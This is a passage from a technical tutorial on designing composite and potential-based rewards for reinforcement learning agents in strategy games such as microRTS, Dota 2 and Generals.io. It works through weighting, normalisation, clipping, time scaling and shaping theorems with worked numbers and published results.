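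A distant win counts for even less while the critic is still untrained. Both microRTS systems calculate advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which combines the rewards that followed an action with the critic's later predictions, in a mixture controlled by a parameter λ, set to 0.95. If the critic does not yet predict a win, a win k steps later adds only (γλ)^k of its value to the advantage. At 100 steps, that is about 0.2%, so a win worth 10 adds about 0.02. As the critic learns which positions lead to wins, its prediction rises when the agent reaches one, and the earlier actions get some of the credit. Intermediate rewards take effect before the critic has learned this, so they dominate early learning by more than the ratio of the weights suggests.

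### Why a very large win reward can slow learning

One way to correct the example is to raise the win reward to about 120. However, Huang and colleagues avoided very large rewards for winning and losing because large numbers could make reinforcement learning perform worse. They call their evidence anecdotal and report no experiment on it, but there are good reasons to expect the problem.

A larger reward for the result adds noise to the agent's total reward. Suppose an agent wins half its games and loses the other half, and we want to measure whether a certain habit earns it one extra resource per game. If the result is worth +10 or −10, it takes about 100 games for the random error in the average reward to fall to 1. If the result is worth ±108.4, it takes nearly 12,000. A good critic reduces this noise because it can often predict the winner before the game ends, but close games remain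 hard to predict, and self-play keeps producing them.

The PPO implementation that Huang and colleagues used adds a further effect. It normalises the advantages in each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose a batch has 100 advantages, with 99 split about evenly between +1 and −1 and one from a surprise win. If the win's advantage is 10, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and the ordinary advantages shrink to an average size of about 0.7. If it is 100, the standard deviation is about 10 and their average size shrinks to about 0.1. The agent then learns much more from the one action with the large advantage than from any of the other 99.

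Large rewards also make the critic harder to train. In the same implementation, the policy and the critic share some layers of the network, and each update has a fixed maximum total size. Errors ten times as large produce corrections ten times as large, and when these exceed the maximum, the policy's part of the update shrinks along with the critic's. A separate rule restrains the critic once its prediction for a position has moved by 0.1 in one round of training, so it takes roughly 100 rounds to learn that a position is worth 10 and roughly 1,000 to learn that it is worth 100.

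A designer can divide all the other weights by 11 instead of multiplying the win reward by 11. The ratio of the win reward to the other weights is the same either way, so the same plans score highest, but the numbers stay small enough for the critic. The noise remains, because it depends on the ratio between the result and the other terms. The more winning dominates the reward, the harder it is to learn from the other terms. A designer should therefore make the win reward only large enough to rank the plans correctly, with some margin.

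### Normalisation and clipping

Training software often changes rewards after the designer has weighted them. The two common changes, normalisation and clipping, affect the balance between terms very differently.

Reward normalisation divides every reward by a measure of how much rewards have varied so far. Berner and colleagues use a running estimate of the standard deviation. If the current estimate is 2, a reward of 10 for a win becomes 5, and a reward of 1 for a harvest becomes 0.5. A win still earns ten times as much as a harvest, and the ranking of plans stays the same. Normalisation therefore helps the critic handle large rewards but cannot repair bad weights. If a long draw earns more than a win before normalisation, it still does afterwards.

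This holds only if the software divides the reward without also subtracting its average. Subtracting a constant at every step lowers the total reward of a long game more than that of a short one. If the average reward is 0.06 per step, a 2,000-step game loses 120 and a 300-step game loses only 18, so the agent can score higher by ending games early, even by losing. Subtracting the average from the advantages, as in the PPO implementation above, does not penalize each step in this way because it happens after the returns are calculated.

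Reward clipping cuts any reward beyond a limit down to that limit. With a limit of 1, the Gym-μRTS rewards for winning, producing a combat unit, harvesting and attacking all become 1, so a win is worth the same as a single harvest. With this clipping, the rush in the example earns 21 and the long draw earns 92.4. Raising the weight for winning doesn't help, because the software cuts the reward back to 1. If the limit applies to the total reward for a step, three workers that harvest at once also earn only as much as one. Clipping protects the critic from large numbers, but it removes the differences the weights are meant to create. PPO's own clipping limits changes in the policy's probabilities and doesn't affect rewards.

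Leenders and colleagues normalise at a different point. Their agent receives one reward for playing well and four others for following commands about its economy, army, position and workers. These rewards have quite different scales. The agent receives 12 for carrying out most commands, 24 for carrying out the command to have two barracks, and 10 for winning the game. If the rewards were simply added together, obeying one command could outweigh winning.

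Instead, they calculate a separate advantage for each of the five rewards, normalise each one, and only then add them:

A = N(A_game) + Σ_j λ_j · N(A_j)

N stands for normalisation, A_j is the advantage for command type j, and λ_j is a multiplier between 0.05 and 1, unrelated to the λ used in advantage estimation. Doubling all the rewards for one type of command would not change the policy's update, because normalisation would cancel the change. Only the multipliers control how much the commands count, and the training program adjusts them according to how reliably the agent obeys.

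The method gives the designer direct control over the balance between groups of terms. Within a group, the weights work as before, because the researchers add the group's terms together before normalising. The method also has a weakness. When a reward hardly varies, its standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies any random variation in the reward.

### Scaling rewards by game time

In Dota 2, heroes grow much stronger during a game. Berner and colleagues give the example of a hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start but later kills many with a single stroke. Stronger heroes gain gold and experience faster, so the late game produces far more reward, positive or negative, than the early game. Without a correction, they explain, the agent learns mostly from the late game and neglects the opening.

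They therefore multiply every reward except the one for the result by a factor that shrinks over the course of the game:

0.6^(T / 10 min)

T is the time since the game began. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and 0.216 after 30. At 45 minutes, about the length of an average game, it is 0.1. A hero that gains 100 gold earns a reward of 0.6 at the start and 0.13 half an hour later. If rewards before scaling grow by two-thirds every ten minutes, to about 4.6 times their original size in half an hour, the factor cancels the growth and every part of the game produces about the same total reward.

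The factor does not apply to the win reward, so it also makes winning relatively more valuable as the game goes on, which the list of weights alone does not show. In less than four minutes of play, the scaled reward for destroying barracks falls from 6 to below 5, the reward for a win, and at 30 minutes it is 1.3. By the time a team can end the game, winning is worth several times as much as destroying another building.

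Discounting and time scaling both give the agent more reward for collecting the same thing earlier, but they measure time from different points. Discounting measures from the present, so a reward gains value as it comes closer. With time scaling, the reward depends on how long the game has run, so gold collected an hour in earns little even if the agent can reach it immediately.

The factor of 0.6 suits the growth of rewards in Dota 2, but not necessarily in other games. For another game, a designer can record some matches, measure how much intermediate reward each stage produces, and choose a factor that cancels the growth. If rewards double every five minutes, the factor is 0.5 per five minutes. On a small microRTS map, the mines may run out before the match reaches its time limit, so rewards may not grow at all. Scaling would then only make the late game count for less.

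### How designers chose their weights

Few published weights come from systematic tests, even though they look precise. The hand-picked Gym-μRTS weights are typical. Berner and colleagues report that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well, and that they set the curve for a hero's health once and never changed it. Partly because a full training run took months, they settled many details of the system, including some large ones, from early trials or kept them from earlier stages of the project.

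The success of these agents shows that their weights were good enough for one game, one training method and one set of opponents, but not that halving or doubling a weight would have given worse results. A designer who copies a weight from another project also needs to copy, or adjust for, the discount factor, normalisation, time scaling and game length, since each changes the weight's effect.

### Checking the weights before training

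A designer can find the worst errors with a spreadsheet before training anything. The steps below use the microRTS example.

1. Write down several plans that a player could plausibly follow, including bad ones. There should be at least one quick win, one slow win, one draw and one loss. Estimate how often each plan collects each term, preferably from recorded games between bots. Check that the player can afford everything in the plan, that it fits into the time limit and that a competent opponent would allow it.

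2. Multiply the counts by the weights and add them up, keeping the result of the game separate. The third column of this table shows the totals for five plans with the Gym-μRTS weights:

| Plan | Intermediate rewards | Total with original weights | Total with intermediate weights divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush, win | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| Rush, loss | 20 | 10 | −9 |
| Long game, win | 128.4 | 138.4 | 16.42 |
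| Long game, draw | 128.4 | 128.4 | 6.42 |
| Long game, loss | 128.4 | 118.4 | −3.58 |

3. Compare the totals with the value of winning. With the original weights, losing a long game pays almost four times as much as winning a quick one. To make every win pay more than every draw, and every draw more than every loss, the reward for winning and the penalty for losing must both be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest intermediate totals. Here the gap is 108.4 and the win reward only 10.

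4. Correct the intermediate weights first. Dividing them by 11 would just be enough, and dividing them by 20 leaves some margin for plans that nobody thought of. A harvest then pays 0.05 and a combat unit 0.2. The last column shows that the plans are now in the right order. If one term causes most of the gap, as combat units do here, it may be better to reduce that term more than the others. Very small weights may also give a beginner too little guidance, in which case the designer can start with larger ones and lower them during training.

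5. Look at the gap that remains between different ways of winning. The slow win still pays 5.42 more than the rush. That is acceptable if the designer wants the agent to build up an economy. Otherwise, the terms that only the slow plan collects need lower weights.

6. Repeat the comparison with discounting at the moments when the agent has to choose, such as when it could either attack or keep harvesting. With the original weights, giving up the long game's income for an attack paid only if the win was less than 44 steps away. With the weights divided by 20, it pays up to about 340 steps away. If an attack on the actual map takes longer than that, the designer has to raise the discount factor or lower the weights further, and then check the totals again.

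7. Find out what the training software does to the rewards. Apply any clipping and time scaling to the table, since they change the order of the plans. Then have the software record the total of each term separately for every training game. If the agent collects 90 harvests where the table assumed 40, the estimate was wrong, and the comparison needs the new number.

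## Adding guidance without changing which strategy is best

With the Gym-μRTS weights, a long draw earned more reward than a quick win. The fix was to shrink the intermediate rewards until every win earned more than every draw, but this is reliable only for the plans the designer thought of. The designer can instead define the intermediate rewards so that they add up to the same total in every game, however the agent plays. The agent still gets a reward soon after a good move, but no plan earns more from these rewards than any other.

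### Scoring positions instead of events

The designer starts with a potential function, φ(s), which gives every position s in the game a score. The score might be the number of soldiers alive, or a weighted sum of soldiers, workers and buildings. When the game moves from position s to position s′, the agent receives this intermediate reward on top of the win/loss reward:

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the learning algorithm's discount factor. Since γ is close to 1, F is roughly the change in the score. The agent gains reward when its position improves and loses about as much when the position gets worse again.

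Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the win/loss reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, meaning which have the highest possible expected return. This holds for any φ, even a badly chosen one.

They also proved that adding any other kind of reward for moving between positions makes a worse policy optimal in some games. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about that game to be sure.

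The theorem explained a kind of failure that researchers had already seen. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the best-known case, from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly. If the extra reward had been based on a potential function, riding away from the goal would have cancelled the reward for approaching it.

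### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a game passes through the positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra rewards add this much to the discounted return:

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂))

After multiplying out, γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²φ(s₂). Only the first and last scores remain. The same happens in a game of any length N:

Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} γ^k·(γφ(s_{k+1}) − φ(s_k)) = γ^N·φ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

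This is a telescoping sum. If the final score φ(s_N) is zero, the total is −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. Adding it therefore lowers the return of every policy from that position by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

For example, if γ is 0.9 and the four scores are 0, 2, 5 and 0, the three rewards are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. Discounted to the start of the game, they are worth 1.8, 2.25 and −4.05, which add up to zero.

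The proof also shows that adding the potential preserves the order of all policies. This matters when a neural network cannot represent the optimal policy, because the best policy it can represent stays the same.

### Why the score must be zero at the end

If the final state's potential, φ(s_N), is not zero, the term γ^N·φ(s_N) stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing how and when the game ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The good ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the worthless ending gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. At the last step, the good ending therefore contributes 100 + 10γ and the worthless one contributes 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

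The solution is to set the potential of the final position to zero and still give the extra reward for the last step. That reward is then −φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels whatever the agent has gained from its position so far. Grześ explains that leaving out the last step's extra reward only moves the problem back by one step, because the positions just before the two endings can have the same difference in potential.

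This doesn't change the difference in reward between winning and losing, although it can look like a punishment for winning. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives −1, and the agent is ahead with a potential of 0.5. The agent receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it wins on the next step and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 if it loses. The difference is 2, the same as without the potential.

Grześ points out that the potential must also be zero in the final position of a game stopped by a time limit. In microRTS, an agent that still has a large army after 2,000 ticks must lose all the reward it received for that army. Otherwise the agent is rewarded for being ahead when time runs out, and the long draw may again give more reward than the win. The same position keeps its normal potential when it occurs in the middle of another game. The potential should also keep its normal value when a training batch stops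 halfway through a game, because the game continues.

### Soldiers produced and soldiers alive

The earlier example of a soldier that dies 100 steps after the agent produces it left discounting aside. The table below adds discounting, with γ at 0.99, and a potential. All amounts are discounted to the moment of production:

| Reward | When the soldier appears | While it lives | When it dies | Total |
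|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each soldier produced | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change in the number of soldiers alive | +1 | 0 | −0.37 | +0.63 |
| Potential equal to the number of soldiers alive | +0.99 | −0.62 | −0.37 | 0 |

With the bonus, the agent can produce and lose one soldier after another and collect 1 each time. Rewarding the change in the number of soldiers also subtracts 1 for each loss, but a loss 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its size, so the agent still gains. The γ in the potential's formula removes this gain by subtracting 0.01 per step while the soldier lives, which exactly offsets the effect of the delay.

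In the earlier microRTS example, using a potential removes the need for a large win reward, which previously had to exceed 108.4 for the rush to have the higher return. If all the intermediate rewards came from a potential, the rush would return 10 − φ(s₀) and the long draw 0 − φ(s₀), ignoring the discounting of the win. The rush would therefore have the higher return however the designer weighted soldiers, workers and buildings.

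Not every reward term can become a potential, because φ depends only on the position. The position includes living workers, standing buildings, stored resources and the enemy's remaining hit points, but not an order to attack, so a designer has to replace a reward for attacking with one for the damage done. Bahrpeyma describes an extension that gives advice about actions, but it preserves the best strategy only if the advice affects how the agent picks its actions without changing the reward.

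The values of the terms also have to be consistent with each other. If each stored resource scores 1 and a soldier that takes 2 resources to produce also scores 1, producing the soldier lowers the total score by 1. This doesn't change the best policy, but it penalizes an agent early in training for building an army. Scoring the soldier at 2 or slightly more avoids the penalty.

### The potential used for Generals.io

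The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* learned from a win/loss reward of +1 or −1 and a potential with three parts:

φ(s) = 0.3·φ_land(s) + 0.3·φ_army(s) + 0.4·φ_castle(s)

Each part compares what the two players have:

φ_x(s) = log(x_agent / x_enemy) / log(max_ratio)

Here x is the number of cells, soldiers or castles, and max_ratio is a constant that keeps each part between −1 and 1. A part is zero when the players are equal. Suppose max_ratio is 10, and the agent has more land and castles than the enemy but the same number of soldiers:

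| Quantity | Agent | Enemy | Log-ratio | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 30 | 20 | 0.176 | 0.3 | 0.053 |
| Army | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Castles | 2 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.4 | 0.120 |
| **Potential** | | | | | **0.173** |

If the agent started from an even position, it has earned about 0.17 in total by reaching this one, roughly a sixth of the reward for a win. The enemy's potential is −0.173.

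The weights also affect when the agent is rewarded for expanding. Suppose both players have one castle and 120 soldiers, and the agent uses 45 soldiers to capture a second castle. The castle part rises by 0.120 and the army part falls by 0.061, so the agent gets an immediate reward. With only 60 soldiers on each side, the army part would fall by 0.181, and the capture would bring a penalty. The two effects balance at about 75 soldiers each. This is only guidance, and an agent that trains for long enough can learn to capture castles earlier or later than these rewards suggest.

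The logarithm of a ratio is undefined when either count is zero, and both players start without castles, so the software needs a rule for that case, such as counting each player's general as a castle. The potential also uses information that the agent lacks. Players can see each other's total land and army on a scoreboard, but not how many castles the enemy has captured out of sight. The theorem still holds, because the added rewards cancel in every game, whatever the agent could see.

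The sign of the reward can confuse someone reading the training logs. With γ at 0.99, an agent whose potential is 0.5 loses 0.005 on every step when nothing changes. Capturing one more cell when it has 30 raises the potential by about 0.004, so the agent receives a slightly negative reward for a good move. It would have received a more negative reward for doing nothing, and only the difference between the two rewards affects which move is better.

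### A first guess about which positions are good

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how extra rewards that always cancel can still help in Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking action a in position s. Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the extra reward F. The other gets no extra reward, but each of its entries starts at φ(s). Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts.

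To see why, suppose γ is 0.9, φ(s) is 0.2, φ(s′) is 0.5, and the game gives no reward on this step. The first learner predicted 0 and received F = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, so its estimate was 0.25 too low. The second learner predicted 0.2 and now expects 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate was also 0.25 too low. Both learners raise their estimates by the same fraction of 0.25.

In the second table, the entry for every action in position s is higher by φ(s). The usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the entries for a position, so this has no effect on them. A potential is therefore a first guess about which positions are good, and the agent corrects it through experience.

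Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence does not carry over to every learning rule or to neural networks in general. For PPO, however, similar algebra applies to the advantages. With V(s) as the critic's prediction and r as the win/loss reward, the algorithm computes the following error at each step:

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + φ(s′)] − [V(s) + φ(s)]

The right-hand side is the error of an agent that gets no extra rewards and whose critic predicts V + φ. The potential therefore serves as a hand-written initial estimate, and the trained critic only has to learn to correct its errors.

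The guidance arises because an action's gain in potential comes immediately, while the matching loss at the end of a long game is so far away that it hardly counts. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95 and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. An action that raises the potential by 0.1 for the rest of a long game then gets an extra advantage of about 0.083. With λ at 1 and complete games, the advantage would include the whole loss, and the potential would not favour any action. Raising λ therefore weakens the guidance, which also fades as the critic learns to predict the later loss.

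The best potential would be the true expected return under optimal play, as Grześ notes. Every mistake would then reduce the agent's reward on the next step. Nobody has that function for a strategy game, but it suggests checking a potential against the results of recorded games. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, a potential of 0.173 in Generals.io corresponds to winning about 58.7% of the time, since 0.587 − 0.413 is about 0.17. If players in such positions win 80% of their games, the potential is too low.

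Bad initial value estimates can slow learning considerably. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the estimates start below the true values, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of positions and actions.

### Games with several players

The original theorem applies to one agent in a fixed environment, which includes training against a scripted bot because the bot's rules do not change. In self-play, the opponent also learns, and the best policy depends on what the opponent does. The usual solution concept is then the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

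*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potentials leave the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. If the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a single-agent problem in which the potential lowers every return by φ(s₀), so its best reply stays the same. This is true for each player. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) independently proved the result for players with different potentials. It also proved the converse, that other kinds of extra reward can change the equilibria.

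A game can have several equilibria, and a potential can affect which one the players learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two cooperating agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. The researchers ran each version of the training 100 times:

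- Without extra rewards, the agents learned to take the risky route and coordinate in 72% of runs.
- With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so in every run.
- With a potential that favoured picking different actions, they never did, and learned to take the safe route instead.
- With a bonus of 30 for picking different actions, which was not based on a potential, they learned to do exactly that and took the loss of 10.

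The misleading potential therefore lowered the agents' score by 1 point per game, while the misleading bonus made them fail completely. But here too, the potential must be zero when the game ends. Grześ shows that if the game ends as soon as the agents pick different actions, and that final position has a large potential, picking different actions becomes a new equilibrium.

The choice among equilibria matters less in one-on-one games such as microRTS and Generals.io. Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected result. In a team game such as Dota 2, the five heroes on a side have to coordinate, and they can settle on a worse arrangement that no single hero can improve by changing its own play. One example is the habit of crowding into one lane, which OpenAI Five's designers tried to break with a penalty.

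### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to change a potential while the agent is still learning, for example to give the army less weight once the agent can fight. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each position keeps the score it had when the agent reached it:

F = γ·φ(s′, t′) − φ(s, t)

Here the agent reached s at time t and s′ at time t′. The sum still telescopes because the score added when the agent arrives at a state is the same as the score subtracted when it leaves.

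Suppose each soldier adds 0.1 to the potential, the agent has 20 soldiers, and the training program lowers this weight to 0.05 in the middle of a game. The agent's current position had a potential of 2 when the agent reached it, so the next reward has to subtract 2, even though the same soldiers now add only 1. If the program recalculates the old potential with the new weight, it subtracts only 1, and the agent permanently keeps an extra reward of 1. The easiest way to avoid this error is to change the weights only between games.

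To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that kept changing. An agent had to solve a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the exit. Each time it entered a cell, the software gave that cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher far from the exit. Both agents took longer to learn than one without extra rewards, but both found the 41-step route. No set of starting estimates can produce the same learning as a changing potential, since they cannot include later changes.

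Errors can also arise when a learning algorithm stores old experience and reuses it. Each stored step has two positions, and Bahrpeyma warns against using the old score for one and an updated score for the other, because the two no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential avoids the mismatch, although the agent then learns from a slightly different reward each time the potential changes. PPO mostly avoids the problem because it discards each batch of games after learning from it.

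### The same best strategy but different play

The theorem doesn't determine what an agent will have learned when training stops. A potential changes which actions look good early in training, and so which positions the agent visits and learns about. Two agents with the same optimal policy can therefore play very differently if training stops before either reaches it.

This seems to have happened in Generals.io. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* reports that without the potential, self-play quickly led to very aggressive play. The agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. With the potential, the agent built up a material advantage, took fewer risks, and won most of its games against the version trained without it. The potential could not have made this style optimal if it was not optimal already. A strategy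 that good defenders can beat is not an equilibrium strategy, so the aggressive agent probably had not finished learning.

The potential may still influence how the trained agent plays. The designers describe a rare failure in which the agent keeps capturing castles without reacting to an attack. Castles have the largest weight in the potential, which may have contributed. But the designers describe the failure more generally, as getting stuck in one mode of play, and no experiment tested whether the weight was a cause.

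Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If discounting makes a distant win worth very little, or the reward for a draw is too high compared with a loss, adding a potential won't fix the problem. It can't make a designer's preferred style optimal either, so someone who wants an agent to build a large economy even when rushing wins more often has to use a reward that changes the best policy, and accept the risk that comes with it.

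### Rewards that only resemble potentials

Many published composite rewards do not meet the theorem's conditions. The intermediate terms in the two microRTS rewards compared earlier all fail to meet them, because they reward the agent for issuing orders and the agent keeps the reward whatever happens next. OpenAI Five's designers modelled their reward loosely on potential functions but state that the theorem's guarantees do not apply to it.

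The reward terms can change which strategy is best, for different reasons. A hero keeps the reward for gaining gold after it spends or loses the gold. The penalty for being in the wrong lane grows every second and never reverses. The health term comes closest to leaving the best strategy unchanged, since a hero loses reward when it is hurt and regains it when it heals. Rewards for destroying towers are less risky than those for gold, because a team cannot destroy the same tower twice. But the team keeps the tower rewards at the end of the game, so a win gives more reward if the team destroyed more towers first.

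Such rewards can still lead to good play, as OpenAI Five suggests. But no theorem rules out a plan that collects reward without winning, so the designer has to compare plans and weights by hand, as in the previous section.

Even a correct potential can change which strategy is best if the training software alters the reward afterwards. Dividing every reward by the same constant is harmless, but clipping can let the agent keep reward it should have lost. If the agent's potential rises by 5 in steps of 1 and then drops back all at once at the end, a limit of 1 cuts the final −5 to −1, and the agent keeps a net reward of 4. Scaling rewards by game time causes a similar problem, because a gain early in the game counts for more than the matching loss later. The designer can avoid this by scaling the potential itself and calculating F from the scaled potential.

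The telescoping sum provides a test for all of these errors. After each game, the software adds up the extra rewards as they stand after all clipping and scaling, discounting each by γ for every step since the start. The total should be −φ(s₀), divided by any constant used to scale all rewards, regardless of who won. If the total is wrong only in games that ran out of time, the software probably failed to set the final potential to zero. If it is wrong in all games, the formula may be using a different γ from the learning algorithm.

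## Deciding whether intermediate rewards are needed

A potential function leaves the best strategy unchanged, but someone still has to design it, choose its weights and check that the software applies it correctly. Rewarding only the result avoids this work. Wins can be too rare at first, as they were for the microRTS agents trained only on results, but larger experiments in Dota 2 and Generals.io have since produced strong agents from the win/loss reward alone.

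### Dota 2 with only the result

Berner and colleagues ran a small-scale version of OpenAI Five's training with only the reward for the game's result. They also lengthened the discounting horizon from 180 seconds to one hour, since a win would otherwise have had almost no value during the opening. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win is discounted to about 0.00003% of its full value with a 180-second horizon, compared with about 47% with a one-hour horizon.

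The researchers measured skill using the TrueSkill rating system, with random play set to 0. A difference of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins roughly 80% of games. The agent trained on results alone reached 155. To the researchers' surprise, it consistently beat a hand-written program that was rated about 100 and could beat beginners but not amateurs.

The agent rewarded only at the end of the game needed far more games to learn than the agent with the composite reward. After watching it play, the researchers judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. The credit assignment problem would produce this pattern, because a fight that decides the game happens shortly before the reward, while an opening move can come as many as 20,000 decisions earlier. The composite reward gives the agent credit for gold and experience within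 the first minutes, and its time scaling gives that early credit extra weight.

The experiment changed the reward and the horizon together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the slower learning. A longer horizon makes returns noisier with any reward. The agent also finished about 100 points below the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions, but that version trained for much longer on much more hardware. The run shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 competently from game results alone, but not whether it can reach championship level that way.

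OpenAI (2018) had seen something similar with an earlier bot for a one-against-one version of the game. With only the win/loss reward, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while halfway through. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70 against 90 for the best bot with a composite reward. (The one-against-one ratings are not comparable with the five-player ones.)

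A tenfold slowdown is tolerable when training takes an hour, but Berner and colleagues needed two months to train a second five-player agent that beat the champion version, even with all their settings already worked out. If the same slowdown applied, training with only the win/loss reward would have taken twenty months. That may be why they called the intermediate rewards important for successful training even though they reported an agent that learned without them.

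OpenAI also describes a case in which longer training made one reward term unnecessary. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. The designers had used a special reward to teach this to the one-against-one bot. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without any reward for it.

### What the potential added in Generals.io

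*Artificial Generals Intelligence* describes an agent built in four stages. The first was behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict human players' moves. The designers kept 16,320 of 347,000 recorded games, dropping those that ran over 500 turns, which often contained strange play, and those that used older versions of the rules or had no highly rated player. After three hours of training on one graphics processor (GPU), the network could beat mediocre players, but its play was narrow and easy to exploit.

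The second stage added self-play with the win/loss reward, and the third added the potential based on land, army and castles. In the fourth stage, the agent played against its three most recent predecessors. A new version replaced the oldest once it won 45% of its games against them. The threshold could be below half because the learner picked its moves with some randomness, while its opponents always played their highest-probability move.

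The designers then had each pair of agents play 2,000 games. The table shows how often the agent in each row beat the agent in each column, with a margin of error of about two percentage points:

| | Cloning only | + self-play | + potential | + population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloning only** | – | 31.2% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| **+ self-play** | 68.8% | – | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| **+ potential** | 73.6% | 71.9% | – | 29.8% |
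| **+ population** | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% | – |

The agent trained with the potential won 71.9% of its games against the agent trained without it. The designers attribute this to the aggressive style that the second agent learned through self-play.

The benefit looks smaller in the first column, where the potential raised the win rate against the cloned agent only from 68.8% to 73.6%. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games. The 71.9% win rate in direct games corresponds to a lead of 163 points, but the two results against the cloned agent imply a lead of only about 41. Much of the advantage in direct games therefore probably came from how the two styles matched up. A designer who tests a reward only by having the two versions play each other can easily overestimate its value.

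Adding the population improved the agent about as much as adding the potential did, with a win rate of 70.2% against the previous stage's agent, and it required no change to the reward. The designers did not try a population with the win/loss reward alone, so more varied opponents might have fixed the aggression on their own. The table also compares only one agent per stage. Playing 2,000 games reliably shows which of two agents is stronger, but a second training run with the same reward could have produced a stronger or weaker agent.

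### A stronger agent without the potential

Two of that agent's designers later worked on a successor that received only the win/loss reward. Straka and colleagues entered it on the game's public one-against-one ladder for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%), including records of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two highest-rated human players. The earlier agent had reached the top 25 and won about 10% of its games against players in the top five. The new agent beat the earlier one 22–1, losing the one game because its connection failed.

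An agent can therefore reach superhuman play in Generals.io without intermediate rewards. But the 22–1 score does not mean that the potential had held the older agent back, because the two projects differed in almost everything else:

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win/loss and potential | Win/loss |
| Starting policy | Copied from human games | Random |
| Opponents in self-play | Three recent predecessors | Current version only |
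| Distance between generals | At least 15 steps | 2–6 steps at first, 17–28 at the end |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer that also receives a history of the enemy's land and army totals |
| Computing | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |

The later agent used 672 GPU-hours, about 19 times as many as the earlier one. The gap in experience was probably even larger, because Straka and colleagues had written a much faster simulator. The old simulator produced about 3,500 game turns per second on a 12-core processor, which would give roughly 450 million turns in 36 hours. The new agent learned from about 40 billion. A project with that much more experience can use a win/loss reward even if that reward needs ten times as many games.

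The new agent also trained without discounting (γ = 1), so a win kept its full value throughout self-play games, which averaged about 730 turns.

Parameter averaging, one of two changes to the training method, also helped. After every training round, the software updates a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds, and the agent plays real opponents using this average. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was rated higher than the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average preserves responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, it reduces the same kind of narrowness that the earlier project addressed with a potential and a population.

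The second change was to learn only from the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. In many positions the game is already decided, so the advantages are close to zero and the agent learns little from those moves. Skipping them let the software complete twice as many rounds in the same time. In 24-hour tests on one GPU, runs that skipped some moves ended 150 to 250 Elo points above runs that used them all.

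### The same agent with and without a potential

Straka and colleagues also ran a comparison in which only the reward differed. Four runs received the win/loss reward, and four received the same reward plus a potential that compared the players' armies and land but not their castles. Both groups used the same four random seeds, one per run, to determine the starting network and other random choices. All eight runs used averaged parameters, started with the generals close together, and trained on 18-by-18-cell boards with one GPU each.

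| Training so far | Average lead with the potential | Games won against the win/loss runs |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 hours (5,000 rounds) | 149 Elo | 75% |
| About 48 hours (10,000 rounds) | 93 Elo | 65% |

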